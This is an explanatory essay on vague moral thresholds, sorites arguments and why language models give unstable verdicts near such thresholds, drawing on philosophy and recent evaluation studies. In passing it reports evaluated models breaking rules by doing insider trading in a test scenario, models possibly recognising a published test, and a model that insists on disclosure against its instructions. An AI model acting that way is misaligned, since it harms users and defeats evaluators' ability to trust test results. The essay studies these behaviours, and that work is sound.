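# Moral Vagueness and Unstable AI Verdicts Near Thresholds

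## What is a vague moral threshold, and what counts as flipping near one?

A moral threshold is the point at which an increase in some relevant quantity changes an act's moral status, for instance from impermissible to permissible. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to harm one person to benefit others unless the benefit is large enough believes in such a threshold. The threshold is vague when it has no evident location: some benefits are clearly too small, others are clearly large enough, and nobody can say whether those in between suffice. Language models now give verdicts on such cases, and near a threshold a model will often judge the harm permissible on one run and impermissible on the next. Philosophers have long argued about what a competent speaker may say about borderline cases of "heap" or "bald", and some of their answers seem to excuse this inconsistency.

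In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, the philosopher Schoenfield (2016) gives an example called Amputations. It is impermissible to amputate one person's arm to save one other person's life, but permissible to do so to save a billion lives. Between these lies a series of cases in which the harm stays the same and the number of lives saved rises by one each time. The verdicts at the two ends differ, so it seems that the verdict must change somewhere, yet no particular number seems to be where it changes. Schoenfield grants that people may dispute the verdicts in any one example. She also builds a series in which a father, Darryl, looks away from his two-year-old daughter in a park. Looking away for one second is fine and for five minutes is not, but it is unclear whether 30 or 31 seconds is fine.

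Sud gives a second, more everyday example in *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*. Regina has promised to go to a friend's party, but on the way a stranger asks for help, and helping would mean missing the party. Regina should keep her promise if the stranger's need is trivial and help if it is serious. The need could also fall anywhere in a series between these two, with each need barely greater than the last. The puzzle has the same structure as the earlier one, although needs can't be counted the way lives can.

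### The sorites argument

Series like these support an argument that goes back to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, who is said to have run it on heaps of grain. (*Soros* is Greek for heap, hence "sorites".) For Amputations it goes:

1. It is impermissible to take an arm to save 1 life.
2. For every number n, if it is impermissible to take an arm to save n lives, then it is impermissible to take an arm to save n + 1 lives.
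3. Therefore, it is impermissible to take an arm to save a billion lives.

The argument repeats one simple logical step. Applying the second premise to 1 life gives a verdict for 2, applying it to 2 gives a verdict for 3, and after 999,999,999 steps the amputation is forbidden even to save a billion lives. But the amputation is clearly permissible to save a billion. The same reasoning also works backwards from a billion, and then seems to show that one may take an arm to save a single life.

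The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out three conditions that a sorites argument must meet. The cases must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the predicate applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the predicate must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other. Amputations meets all three if one accepts the verdicts on the two end cases.

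The problem comes from the second premise, which expresses what philosophers, following Crispin Wright, call tolerance. A predicate is tolerant if a small enough step never takes it from applying to not applying. The premise is hard to give up because denying it sounds so odd. It would mean telling a surgeon, for example, that 1,000 lives are too few to justify operating and 1,001 are enough. One more life adds something to the case for operating, but it is hard to believe that it could turn a forbidden act into a permitted one.

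In classical logic, though, rejecting the second premise implies a sharp cutoff that nobody can find. If the premise is false, the amputation is impermissible at some number of lives n and permissible at n + 1. Dougherty surveys the responses in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*. Epistemicists accept the cutoff and hold that we cannot know where it lies. Indeterminists hold that no fact settles some of the middle cases, either because our words can be made precise in several acceptable ways or because the moral world itself is unsettled. The choice between these positions matters for views that forbid harm up to a threshold. Schoenfield reports an objection by Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander that any such threshold would be unacceptably arbitrary. She responds that if moral vagueness lies in the world, it is not clear that such a threshold exists.

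There is also an informal version, called the forced march, in which an examiner leads a speaker along the series one case at a time and accepts only "yes" or "no". The speaker must switch answers at some point and usually cannot justify switching there. An experiment that gives a language model every case in a series and accepts only "permissible" or "impermissible" is nearly a forced march. The important difference is that the speaker remembers the previous answer, while a model that gets each case in a fresh conversation has no record of it.

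### Why more facts do not help

The cases in the middle are borderline cases, where the predicate neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even though all the relevant facts are known. This condition excludes ordinary ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who looks as if he might be obese. His mother cannot tell by looking, so she calculates his body mass index. If that doesn't settle the question, she can consult a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle it.

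The same test applies to the case of the arm. If a surgeon does not know whether the operation will save 40 people or 40,000, better information could fix her problem. But if she knows that it will save exactly 1,000 people, who they are, what the man will suffer and how he will live afterwards, she may still be unable to say whether she is allowed to cut off the man's arm. Sud describes Regina as being in the same position. She seems to know everything that counts for and against breaking the promise, yet it remains unclear what she ought to do.

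Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity when a model gives two different answers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of "harmful", which is ambiguous because it has several distinct senses. It is also vague, because even within one sense, such as emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a given case qualifies. Similarly, "permissible" can mean lawful or morally allowed. If one run of a model used the legal sense and another the moral sense, specifying the sense in the question would remove the disagreement, but it would not settle a borderline case.

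The borderline region has no clear edges either, just as dusk has no exact minute at which it starts. So "near the threshold" is also vague. If we excuse a model for flipping near the threshold, we will find some flips, perhaps at 50 lives, where it is unclear whether the excuse applies.

Schoenfield mentions two moral theories that leave no room for vagueness about what is permissible. One is a utilitarianism that always requires the act producing the most pleasure, provided it is never vague which act that is. The other ranks acts as better or worse and doesn't use on/off words like "permissible" at all. She suspects that most plausible theories will leave at least some vagueness about what is permissible.

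### How one model gives two answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Each run samples a new reply, so when a model is asked whether a surgeon may take one man's arm to save 1,000 people, its reply has some probability of ending in "permissible" and some of ending in "impermissible".

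A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. Take the simplest case, a model that must reply with one of two words, and let d be the amount by which the score for "permissible" exceeds the score for "impermissible". At temperature T,

probability of "permissible" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

With a narrow gap of d = 0.4, the model permits the amputation in about 60% of runs at temperature 1 and about 69% at temperature 0.5. With a gap of d = 5 it permits it in more than 99% of runs at either setting. The same randomness is present everywhere along the series, but it shows up as flipping only where the scores are close. (Close scores are a fact about the model. Whether the case is also morally borderline is another matter.)

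A model's replies often vary even at temperature 0, where it always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to how busy the server is. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round at each step. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply is then generated from that token.

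The effect of temperature on a model's behavior depends on the model. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran seven models through an insider-trading scenario, 300 times at each temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every setting.

Wording is a separate source of variation that doesn't depend on randomness, because a reworded question is a different input and produces different scores.

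Researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly because a single answer reveals so little. The verdict rate is the share of runs in which the model gives a stated verdict on a case. If it judges the amputation for 1,000 lives permissible in 55 of 100 runs, the verdict rate for "permissible" is 0.55, with a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. If a model had one fixed cutoff and no noise, a plot of this rate against the number of lives would be a step, at 0 up to the cutoff and 1 beyond it. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts that step with the smooth S-shaped curve that the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1907 for words like "heap". This curve results if the speaker's cutoff varies around some average from one judgment to the next. Égré also cites experiments in which people disagreed with one another, and with themselves, over whether an elevator is a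 vehicle.

### Three things "unstable" can mean

Complaints that a model's moral verdicts are unstable run together at least three different findings. (The numbers in the examples are invented.)

A model's verdict can flip between identical runs, where the wording and the case stay the same. For example, a model that answers the same question about 1,000 lives in a hundred runs might permit the amputation in 55 and forbid it in 45. At that verdict rate, two runs picked at random disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or just under one half. At a rate of 0.95, they would disagree about one time in ten. Libert and colleagues treat rates near one half as a defect, which they call a lack of decisiveness. They score decisiveness as 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the verdict rate, so a rate of 0.95 scores 0.81 and a rate of 0.55 scores 0.01.

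A verdict can also flip between rewordings, when the wording changes but the case does not. Asked "May a surgeon take one man's arm to save 1,000 people?", the model permits it in 90 runs of 100. Told that 1,000 people will die unless a surgeon takes one man's arm, and asked whether she may, it permits it in 15. A tester who tried only one wording would conclude that the model had a fairly settled view. In practice, flips between rewordings and flips between runs of the same prompt can happen at different rates. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models nearly 3,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. The models disagreed with themselves on 4 to 13% of the dilemmas when nothing changed. Small surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, mostly within that background noise, but retelling the story from another point of view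 flipped 24.3%.

A reversal requires two different cases, such as when the model permits the amputation if it saves 900 lives but forbids it if it saves 1,000, all else equal. Over repeated runs, a reversal could be a permission rate that rises from 30% for 800 lives to 70% for 900, then falls to 40% for 1,000.

Single answers are poor evidence of a reversal in the rates. Suppose the rate of "permissible" verdicts rises, as it should, from 0.45 at 900 lives to 0.55 at 1,000. Someone who asks each question once still has a 0.45 × 0.45 chance, about 20%, of getting "permissible" for 900 and "impermissible" for 1,000.

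### The defence from vagueness, and what it has to face

The defence of flipping is that "permissible" is vague, so it has borderline cases, which a competent judge may decide either way. If amputating to save 1,000 lives is a borderline case, a model that permits it on one run and forbids it on another has made no mistake. Flipping at one life or at a billion would still be a mistake, because those cases aren't borderline.

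Several accounts of vagueness support the middle step. Wright (2005), in *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule-Following*, observes that competent people have weak, conflicting and unstable opinions about borderline cases, and that one judge may have no view today and lean one way on another occasion without being any less competent. He calls the borderline area one of "expectable and admissible divergence". Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, holds that a competent speaker can judge some cases either way without misusing the words or getting the facts wrong. *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* adds that the speaker may decline to answer. Diana Raffman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her theory, expects one speaker to stop applying "old" at different ages on different occasions, with no error on any of them.

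These authors mostly have words like "bald", "old" and "expensive" in mind, and what they say doesn't automatically apply to "permissible". Wright extends his leniency to verdicts that are suitably sensitive and qualified, and a model's flat "impermissible" may well not meet that standard. Sud thinks the cases themselves differ. Once people agree that a man is borderline bald, it is odd to keep wondering whether he is really bald. Regina can sensibly keep wondering what she should do, even if she will never find out, so Sud calls hers only a "quasi-borderline" case. He borrows a test from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone who had to sort a borderline man into "bald" or "not bald" would happily toss a coin, but would not be comfortable settling a moral comparison that way.

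The defence must also be consistent with monotonicity, the requirement that a series of verdicts not switch back after changing. In Amputations, if a model permits taking the arm to save m lives, it must permit taking the arm to save any larger number, all else equal. This is because every reason to operate to save 900 people is also a reason to operate to save 1,000, and the operation saves another hundred people. Libert and colleagues state the rule for rising stakes along a single scale: a verdict may flip once at some threshold, but "it may not oscillate". The rule doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Cutoffs at 40 lives and at four million both satisfy it, so even someone who thinks there is no fact about the right cutoff can accept it.

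The freedom to answer each borderline case either way is hard to reconcile with a requirement that verdicts never reverse, meaning that a model never forbids a case after permitting an earlier one in the series. If a model judges ten borderline cases independently, with even odds on each, there are 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts. Only 11 of them contain no reversal, including the two that never switch, so the model will produce a reversal about 99 times in 100. Yet its rate of permitting is 0.5 for every case, which passes a monotonicity test on rates.

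## What do AI verdicts do as the stakes rise step by step?

One way to look for a model's cutoff is to raise one quantity step by step, keep the rest of the case the same, and record the verdict each time. Libert and colleagues did this with nine models and three moral dilemmas. As the stakes rose, verdict rates mostly moved in one direction or hardly moved, so reversals were fairly rare. But near-even splits were common, and rewording a case could change the verdicts almost completely.

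### Three dilemmas with five levels each

In each dilemma, the model has a job and one decision to make. In the first, it monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter an intervention code, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In the second, it provides technical support for a smart-home company, with instructions to recommend an upgrade to customers whose plan doesn't suit their needs. The customer is elderly and confused, and has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks what the company does with personal data. The model has the answer, but its instructions are to link to the privacy policy instead.

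The stakes rise over five levels. The leak grows from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. The upgrade's price goes from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The data go from a name and email address to financial details and medical records.

The researchers wrote every level in five wordings, with the same facts and numbers in each, and ran each wording 100 times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 2,500 runs per model per dilemma. For each dilemma, a program checked whether the model took one particular action (entering the code, recommending the upgrade or disclosing the detail). Waiting for a human counted as not taking it. A "verdict" here is therefore an action. The researchers didn't ask the model whether the action was permissible, and a model could in principle act one way and judge another.

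The leak is the closest of the three dilemmas to Amputations, because there is a standing objection to acting and the harm that acting would prevent keeps growing. But only the upgrade has a plausible clear case at each end. Recommending a cheap upgrade may well help the customer, and recommending one that takes half her pension harms her. In the other two dilemmas, Libert and colleagues point out, the moral pull gets stronger along the series but is always in the same direction.

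### How the scores work

The monotonicity score, M, compares how far the verdict rate travels with how far it gets. Let p₁ to p₅ be the share of runs at each level in which the model takes the action, pooled over the five wordings, so that each rate rests on 500 runs. Then

total movement T = |p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + |p₄ − p₃| + |p₅ − p₄|

net movement N = |p₅ − p₁|.

If the rate only ever moves one way, T and N are equal. If it turns back at any point, T is larger than N. Sampling noise produces small turns even when the underlying rate is constant, so Libert and colleagues calculate the gap E that noise alone would lead one to expect, and correct for it:

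M = N / (T − E) if T − N is larger than both E and 0.008; otherwise M = 1.

To get E, they use the fact that the average absolute difference between two noisy estimates of the same rate is √(2/π) times the standard deviation of that difference. With s² = p(1 − p)/500 as the sampling variance at each level,

E = √(2/π) × [√(s₁² + s₂²) + √(s₂² + s₃²) + √(s₃² + s₄²) + √(s₄² + s₅²) − √(s₁² + s₅²)].

In an invented example, a model recommends the upgrade in 90%, 70%, 40%, 10% and then 30% of runs. The total movement is 1.0 and the net movement is 0.6. E is about 0.06, so M is about 0.64. Without the rise at the end, M would be 1.

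M treats a rising rate and a falling one alike, because the researchers didn't want to decide in advance which way a verdict should move. A model whose rate never changes also gets a perfect score.

M can also mislead because it measures a reversal relative to the rate's other changes. A rate that goes 50%, 56%, 50%, 50%, 50% and one that goes 96%, 70%, 30%, 2%, 8% both contain a six-point reversal. The first scores 0, because it ends where it began, while the second scores about 0.93. Counting low M scores is therefore not quite the same as counting reversals.

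The decisiveness score, D, takes the formula for a single case, 1 − 4p(1 − p), and averages it over the levels:

D = 1 − 4 × (the average over the five levels of p(1 − p)).

D averages a separate score for each level, so a clean switch from one verdict to the other between levels doesn't lower it. A model that always recommends the upgrade at the two lowest prices and never at the other three has D = 1, even though it recommends the upgrade 40% of the time overall. If it were evenly split at one level and unanimous at the other four, D would be 0.8.

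### Verdicts mostly move one way

Only five of the 27 pairings of nine models with three dilemmas had an M below 0.9. In the chemical leak dilemma, every model had an M of 1.0. Each model that wasn't already intervening almost every time became more likely to intervene as the leak got worse.

This is good evidence that models don't switch back and forth as stakes rise. It is weaker evidence that they have thresholds, because a model whose verdicts barely change also counts as consistent, even though it has no cutoff anywhere in the series. Several of the smaller models did what the engineer asked at every level of the leak, and Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large recommended the upgrade at nearly constant rates whatever it cost.

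Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. This is roughly what one would hope for if the cases at either end are clear and the ones in between are difficult.

In the same series, GPT-5.4's recommendation rate fell until the fourth level and then rose at the fifth, so it recommended an upgrade costing half the confused customer's pension more often than a somewhat cheaper one. People can disagree about the highest fair price, but it's hard to think of a view on which the more expensive upgrade is more acceptable. With 500 runs per level, the sampling error on each rate is about two percentage points at most, so chance can't explain a reversal much bigger than that.

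A steady verdict isn't always a good one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the data policy in the financial dilemma almost every time and scored a D of 1.0. It still insisted on disclosing in a variant where the legal team tells the model that its internal documents contain errors and the customer says she would rather read the policy online. Libert and colleagues warn that training a model to raise these scores might make it rigid, since holding one firm preference may be the easiest way to score well.

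### Near-even splits along the whole series

The financial dilemma produced the most indecision. Six of the nine models had a D below 0.20 there. If a model's rate is the same at every level, a D that low means the rate is between about 28% and 72%. These models were divided more or less throughout, and for most of them the kind of data made little difference. If the difficulty came from a threshold, one would expect them to be unanimous at the ends and divided in the middle.

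That pattern doesn't fit the defence from vagueness very well, at least as a defence of flipping *near* a threshold. One could reply that the whole dilemma is borderline: perhaps disclosing against a mild instruction is a close call whether the data are email addresses or medical records. That is possible, but then raising the stakes has not taken the case from a clear "no" to a clear "yes", and the five levels are not a sorites series at all. (Whether a near-even rate is a fault in itself is a separate question.)

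D also can't show how often a model gives different verdicts to the same prompt, because it pools the wordings. If three wordings always led a model to disclose and two never did, the pooled rate would be 60% and D would be 0.04, even though identical runs always gave the same verdict. D therefore can't establish Libert and colleagues' claim that these models give opposite verdicts to the same prompt about half the time.

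Their stability score, S, helps to separate the two. It is 1 when all five wordings produce the same rates and 0 when they split as evenly as possible between "always" and "never". On the financial dilemma, Llama 3.3 had an S of 0.59 and a D of 0.15. A rough calculation from those two numbers puts about a fifth of the variation in its verdicts between wordings and the rest between runs of the same wording. On that estimate, two runs of the same prompt would disagree about a third of the time.

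### Wording can outweigh the stakes

At one level of one dilemma, changing only the wording moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict rate by 99 percentage points. The largest such gap was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and 88 for Kimi K2.6. Mistral Large had the smallest maximum, at 46 points, and the other eight models all exceeded 50 on at least one dilemma.

A gap of 99 points means that one wording nearly always led to the action and another almost never did, so the model was decisive both times. It may have a fairly sharp cutoff that moves with the wording, so that the same level of stakes falls above it in one version and below it in another. This would differ from hesitating over a hard case, although the rates pooled across wordings would look the same.

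In an earlier test, the same researchers compared different kinds of rewording. They varied the insider-trading scenario by changing the company's name, the manager's name, the names of the software tools, the formatting or the sentences, and ran each version 300 times. Llama 3.3 broke the rules in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on the version. Among models that engaged with the scenario, changing incidental names had weak to moderate effects, while rewriting the sentences had strong ones. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rules in 27,000 runs of the altered scenarios. The experiment can't show whether these models reliably avoid insider trading or have learned to recognise a published test, which is partly why the researchers wrote three new dilemmas.

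### When a smooth curve hides sharp cutoffs

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, which is much closer to the number of lives in Amputations. They used nine dilemmas in which acting saves some people and sacrifices others. Each had eight variants, depending on whether the agent uses direct force, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent benefits. Across these 72 tasks they tested seven ratios, from 1:10 through 1:1 to 10:1, and told the model to answer only "yes" or "no".

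When six models read the dilemmas as text, most produced an S-shaped curve, with few "yes" answers at bad ratios and more at good ones. Llama-3.2-90B's share of "yes" answers rose from about 0.1 at 1:10 to 0.6 at 10:1. This resembles the gradual curve that Borel proposed for words like "heap", and it might mean that the model has a vague threshold, with a wide region where it could answer either way.

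The conclusion doesn't follow, because of what the numbers count. Yang and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, without random sampling, so they were not measuring how often a model changes its answer to one question. A value of 0.6 means that the model said "yes" to about 60% of the dilemmas at that ratio. A model with a perfectly sharp cutoff in every dilemma would still produce a smooth average if the cutoffs were in different places. Here is an invented example with five dilemmas:

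| Lives saved to lives lost | 1:10 | 1:1 | 2:1 | 5:1 | 10:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilemma A | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dilemma B | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dilemma C | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dilemma D | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Dilemma E | no | no | no | no | no |
| Share of "yes" | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The bottom row climbs steadily, but no dilemma has a region of uncertainty. The real data quite likely show something similar, since the variants differ in ways that matter to many people. Someone might divert a trolley to save two people but refuse to push a man off a bridge to save ten.

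An average can also hide reversals. Suppose ten of the 72 tasks go from "no" to "yes" between two neighbouring ratios, and four go from "yes" to "no". The share of "yes" still rises by about eight points, as expected, although in four tasks the model has accepted the worse ratio and refused the better one. To find out what produces a rising curve, one would have to plot each dilemma separately and run each question many times.

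At the 1:10 end of the Llama curve, the model was willing, in about a tenth of cases, to sacrifice ten people for every one it saved. The vagueness of "permissible" doesn't explain those verdicts. At the other end, 10:1, it still refused in about 40% of cases. Its cutoff in those dilemmas may be 50:1 or a million to one, or it may not have one.

Many of the curves also flattened when the same models were given the dilemmas as pictures that included the text. Llama-3.2-90B stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B answered "yes" about a tenth of the time in text, but nearly always with pictures, whatever the ratio.

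### Series where nothing moral is at stake

If models also reverse their answers when they compare investments or estimate probabilities, the vagueness of "permissible" can't fully explain their reversals. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

The cleanest cutoffs come from gambles. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount of play-money tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. In the basic version, the sure amount rose from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, with 50 runs at each step. Because these runs repeat a single question, the curve describes one series rather than an average over many.

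Most frontier models switched from always gambling to always taking the sure amount when that amount rose by a single step. GPT-5.6 Sol switched when it rose from 9 to 10 tokens, about the gamble's average payout, whether the winnings were for itself, a person or another AI. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed their choices more gradually in several settings, as people usually do. Qwen3-8B, a small model, failed the monotonicity check in a setting where the tokens determined how strongly someone would steer an AI's future replies towards helpfulness.

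Mikaelson and colleagues think the models switch sharply because they follow a simple rule of choosing the option with the higher average payout. A calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so a model that relies on it will look very stable. Their review of the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When GPT models chose the higher average, the share of answers that never engaged with the story around the gamble rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5, which more often weighed other considerations against the average, was the least stable of the four frontier models they compared.

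They also found stability without this rule. In some scenarios a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, and models consistently avoided it even when the gamble had the better average. Rewording these scenarios shifted the switching point by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. When the bad outcome was just a lower number, and nothing indicated whether to maximise or play safe, rewording shifted the point by 0.15 to 0.24. They tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the scenario lets it commit to one norm, and unstable when it has to choose between norms each time.

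If they are right, we would expect trouble with Amputations. The case states the number of lives but not how many lives outweigh an arm. A model that adopted a rule such as "operate for at least 1,000 lives" would switch verdicts in a single step. It would be just as stable with a threshold of 40, so its stability would not be evidence that it had found the right number.

Investment choices look even more orderly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of portfolios with stated expected returns and risks. In some pairs, one portfolio had both the higher expected return and the lower risk. All twelve models scored 1.000 for monotonicity, meaning they were more likely to choose the better portfolio in every such pair.

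This test is easier than it sounds, because the model sees both options at once and would still pass if it picked the worse portfolio in 40% of runs. Buchanan and Foster also ran each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position in the list. Several models had such a strong preference of this kind that they nearly always chose the same label when the two portfolios were identical. Another of their tests does follow a series. It gradually improves one portfolio until it overtakes a fixed alternative, and checks that the model's preference switches, but not that it switches only once.

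Probability judgments are much less orderly. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave five models sets of four scenarios in which the evidence for an outcome steadily strengthens or weakens. For example, a model might rate from 0 to 100 how likely a student is to pass if she has attended few, half, most or all of her classes. The answers should move in one direction. In English, between 27.8% and 33.3% of the comparisons went the wrong way. *OptimismBench* repeated the test in ten languages with three of the models, and the figures ranged from 26% to 47%.

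The same models rarely made the simpler mistake of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone (0 to 10% of cases). Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects such one-step errors more easily than it teaches a model to update consistently over four steps.

Differences between the tests probably explain part of the contrast with the portfolios. The models judged each probability in a separate prompt, so they could not compare the scenarios. They also had to turn verbal evidence into a number, except when a scenario stated the probability outright, in which case they repeated it. A scale of 0 to 100 also records small changes that a yes-or-no verdict would hide, so an answer of 71 followed by 70 counts as a reversal. Two of the five models reversed on exactly a third of the comparisons, which one misplaced scenario in every set of four could produce, so the ordering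 of the scenarios may also need checking.

Moral verdicts share features with both tests. Amputations states its numbers, as the portfolio test does, but a model that sees one case at a time has to judge each on its own, as in the probability test. Reversals should be rarer than in the probability test because the answers are yes or no, except near the cutoff, where a small variation in the model's judgment is enough to change the answer.

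In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran checks of this kind by asking models to forecast quantities that can only move one way, such as the men's 100-metre world record in successive years. GPT-3.5-turbo badly broke the pattern on 42% of questions and GPT-4 on 16%. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, along with better and worse versions of each record. In 78 cases (5%), it denied a suspect bail but granted it when the record was worse. Fluri and colleagues attributed the low rate to the small number of facts in each case, which made a simple rule easy to apply.

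### What falls between the steps

Five levels are too few to study a borderline region. If someone tested Amputations at 1 life, 100, 10,000, a million and a billion, and the borderline cases ran from 500 to 50,000, only one of the five levels would be borderline. A reversal requires at least two borderline cases, because a series with one borderline case between clear cases switches exactly once whichever way the model decides it. A high M may therefore only mean that too few of the levels were borderline.

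When the stakes are counted in lives or dollars, one could fix this by adding more steps. The levels in Libert and colleagues' experiment are harder to subdivide because there is no obvious halfway point between a wildlife reserve and a school.

Pooling the wordings also hides some reversals. If one wording takes a model from 80% to 20% between two levels and another takes it from 20% to 80%, the average stays at 50% and M does not reflect the reversal. Even where the rate rises smoothly, the individual verdicts may not form a consistent series.

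Three dilemmas are also a small sample, and the results varied widely between them. On an overall score that combines M, D, S and a test of whether the model takes an option that everyone involved wants, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the financial dilemma. A fourth dilemma could easily change the overall results. Libert and colleagues present their numbers to demonstrate the method, not to rank models.

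They also measured consistency without comparing the models to people. They therefore don't have to take a position on how much an upgrade may cost, but they also can't tell which of the five prices are borderline. If a model's verdicts split evenly at the third price, the case may be hard, or the model may be undecided about an easy one.

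## If there is a sharp moral line that no one can locate, is flipping an error?

If there were an exact highest price at which the assistant may recommend the upgrade, some of the answers in an even split at the third price would be wrong, however hard the case. Epistemicists hold that every vague word, including "permissible", has a sharp cutoff, even though we can't locate it. On this view, a model that permits an amputation on one run and forbids the same amputation on the next has given one true answer and one false one.

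Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, calls this view "bizarre-seeming" and thinks its defenders must explain why anyone should believe the cutoffs exist and why we can't find them. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who did the most to popularise epistemicism, offers both explanations.

His argument for the cutoffs, as Wright sets it out, starts by supposing that a borderline amputation is neither truly permissible nor truly not permissible. Saying "it is true that the amputation is permissible" is the same as saying that the amputation is permissible. So if "the amputation is permissible" isn't true, the amputation is not permissible. By the same reasoning, if "the amputation is not permissible" isn't true, then it is not the case that the amputation is not permissible. These conclusions contradict each other, so one of the two answers must be true. Wright avoids this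 conclusion by treating a borderline case as one that nothing has settled either way, rather than one where neither answer is true.

### Why nobody could find the cutoff

Williamson's second explanation is that what a word like "bald" refers to depends on how a whole community uses it, and the community could easily have used it slightly differently. Suppose someone guesses, correctly, that being bald is having fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp. If usage had been very slightly different, "bald" would have referred to having fewer than 3,831. The guesser would not have noticed the difference, would have said the same words, and would have been wrong. The correct guess therefore depends too much on luck to count as knowledge.

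The same reasoning applies to Amputations. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "permissible", as we actually use it, requires at least 1,000 lives, and that slightly stricter usage would have made it 1,010. A model that answers "permissible" for 1,004 lives is right, but usage could easily have been stricter, and the model could then have given the same answer and been wrong. No small shift in usage would make the answer false for a billion lives, so in that case we can know that it is true. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* gives the general condition: on Williamson's account, we can know a sentence only if it is true on every interpretation that the language could easily have had without our noticing.

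Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, adds that this explanation predicts the blurred edges of the borderline region, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. But Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, argue that even for ordinary words, it doesn't adequately account for our ignorance of borderline cases.

### One false verdict and two overconfident ones

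If a model permits the amputation in 55 of 100 runs, then on this view either 45 or 55 of its verdicts are false, and nobody can tell which. Any flip therefore means that the model was wrong at least once. A model that permits the amputation in all 100 runs has given either no false verdicts or 100, so its consistency doesn't show that it was right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts borderline cases with alternative spellings. Someone who writes "judgment" and learns that "judgement" is also correct has no reason to change anything. But someone who believes a ferry is seaworthy, and learns that it is only borderline seaworthy, should become less confident. Two people arguing about the ferry should both become agnostic. Two runs of a model that disagree about an amputation are in much the same position. One verdict is true, but neither run had good enough grounds to state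 its verdict without qualification.

The philosopher Robert Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, starts from the idea that if epistemicism is right, uncertainty about borderline cases is ordinary uncertainty, like not remembering whether you locked the door. He mentions three ways to represent it, each a candidate for the model's attitude: a middling degree of confidence, suspended judgment, and a range of degrees of confidence. The first is the easiest to calculate with.

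A confidence of 0.7 that an act is permissible is different from a verdict rate of 0.7. A model could report the confidence in the same words on every run. If it instead expresses its uncertainty by alternating between verdicts, someone who asks once gets an unqualified "permissible" or "impermissible" and no hint that other runs gave the opposite answer. A confidence of 0.7 also gives the model no reason to permit the act seven times in ten, just as someone who is 70% sure that a bridge will hold should probably stay off it every time.

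Alternating also makes the model less accurate. Suppose 0.7 is the right degree of confidence that the act is permissible. A model that always answers "permissible" has a 70% chance of being right on any given run. A model that answers "permissible" in 70% of runs has only a 58% chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

### What alternating costs

Some mistakes are worse than others. Take the confused customer from Libert and colleagues' experiment, and suppose that at the third price the model is 70% confident that it may recommend the upgrade. Suppose also that wrongly permitting the recommendation costs 4, because she loses money she needs, and that wrongly forbidding it costs 1. The expected cost of a policy is its cost in each possibility, weighted by the model's confidence in that possibility:

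| Policy | Cost if permissible (0.7) | Cost if impermissible (0.3) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always forbid | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Always permit | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Permit in 70% of runs | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.05 |

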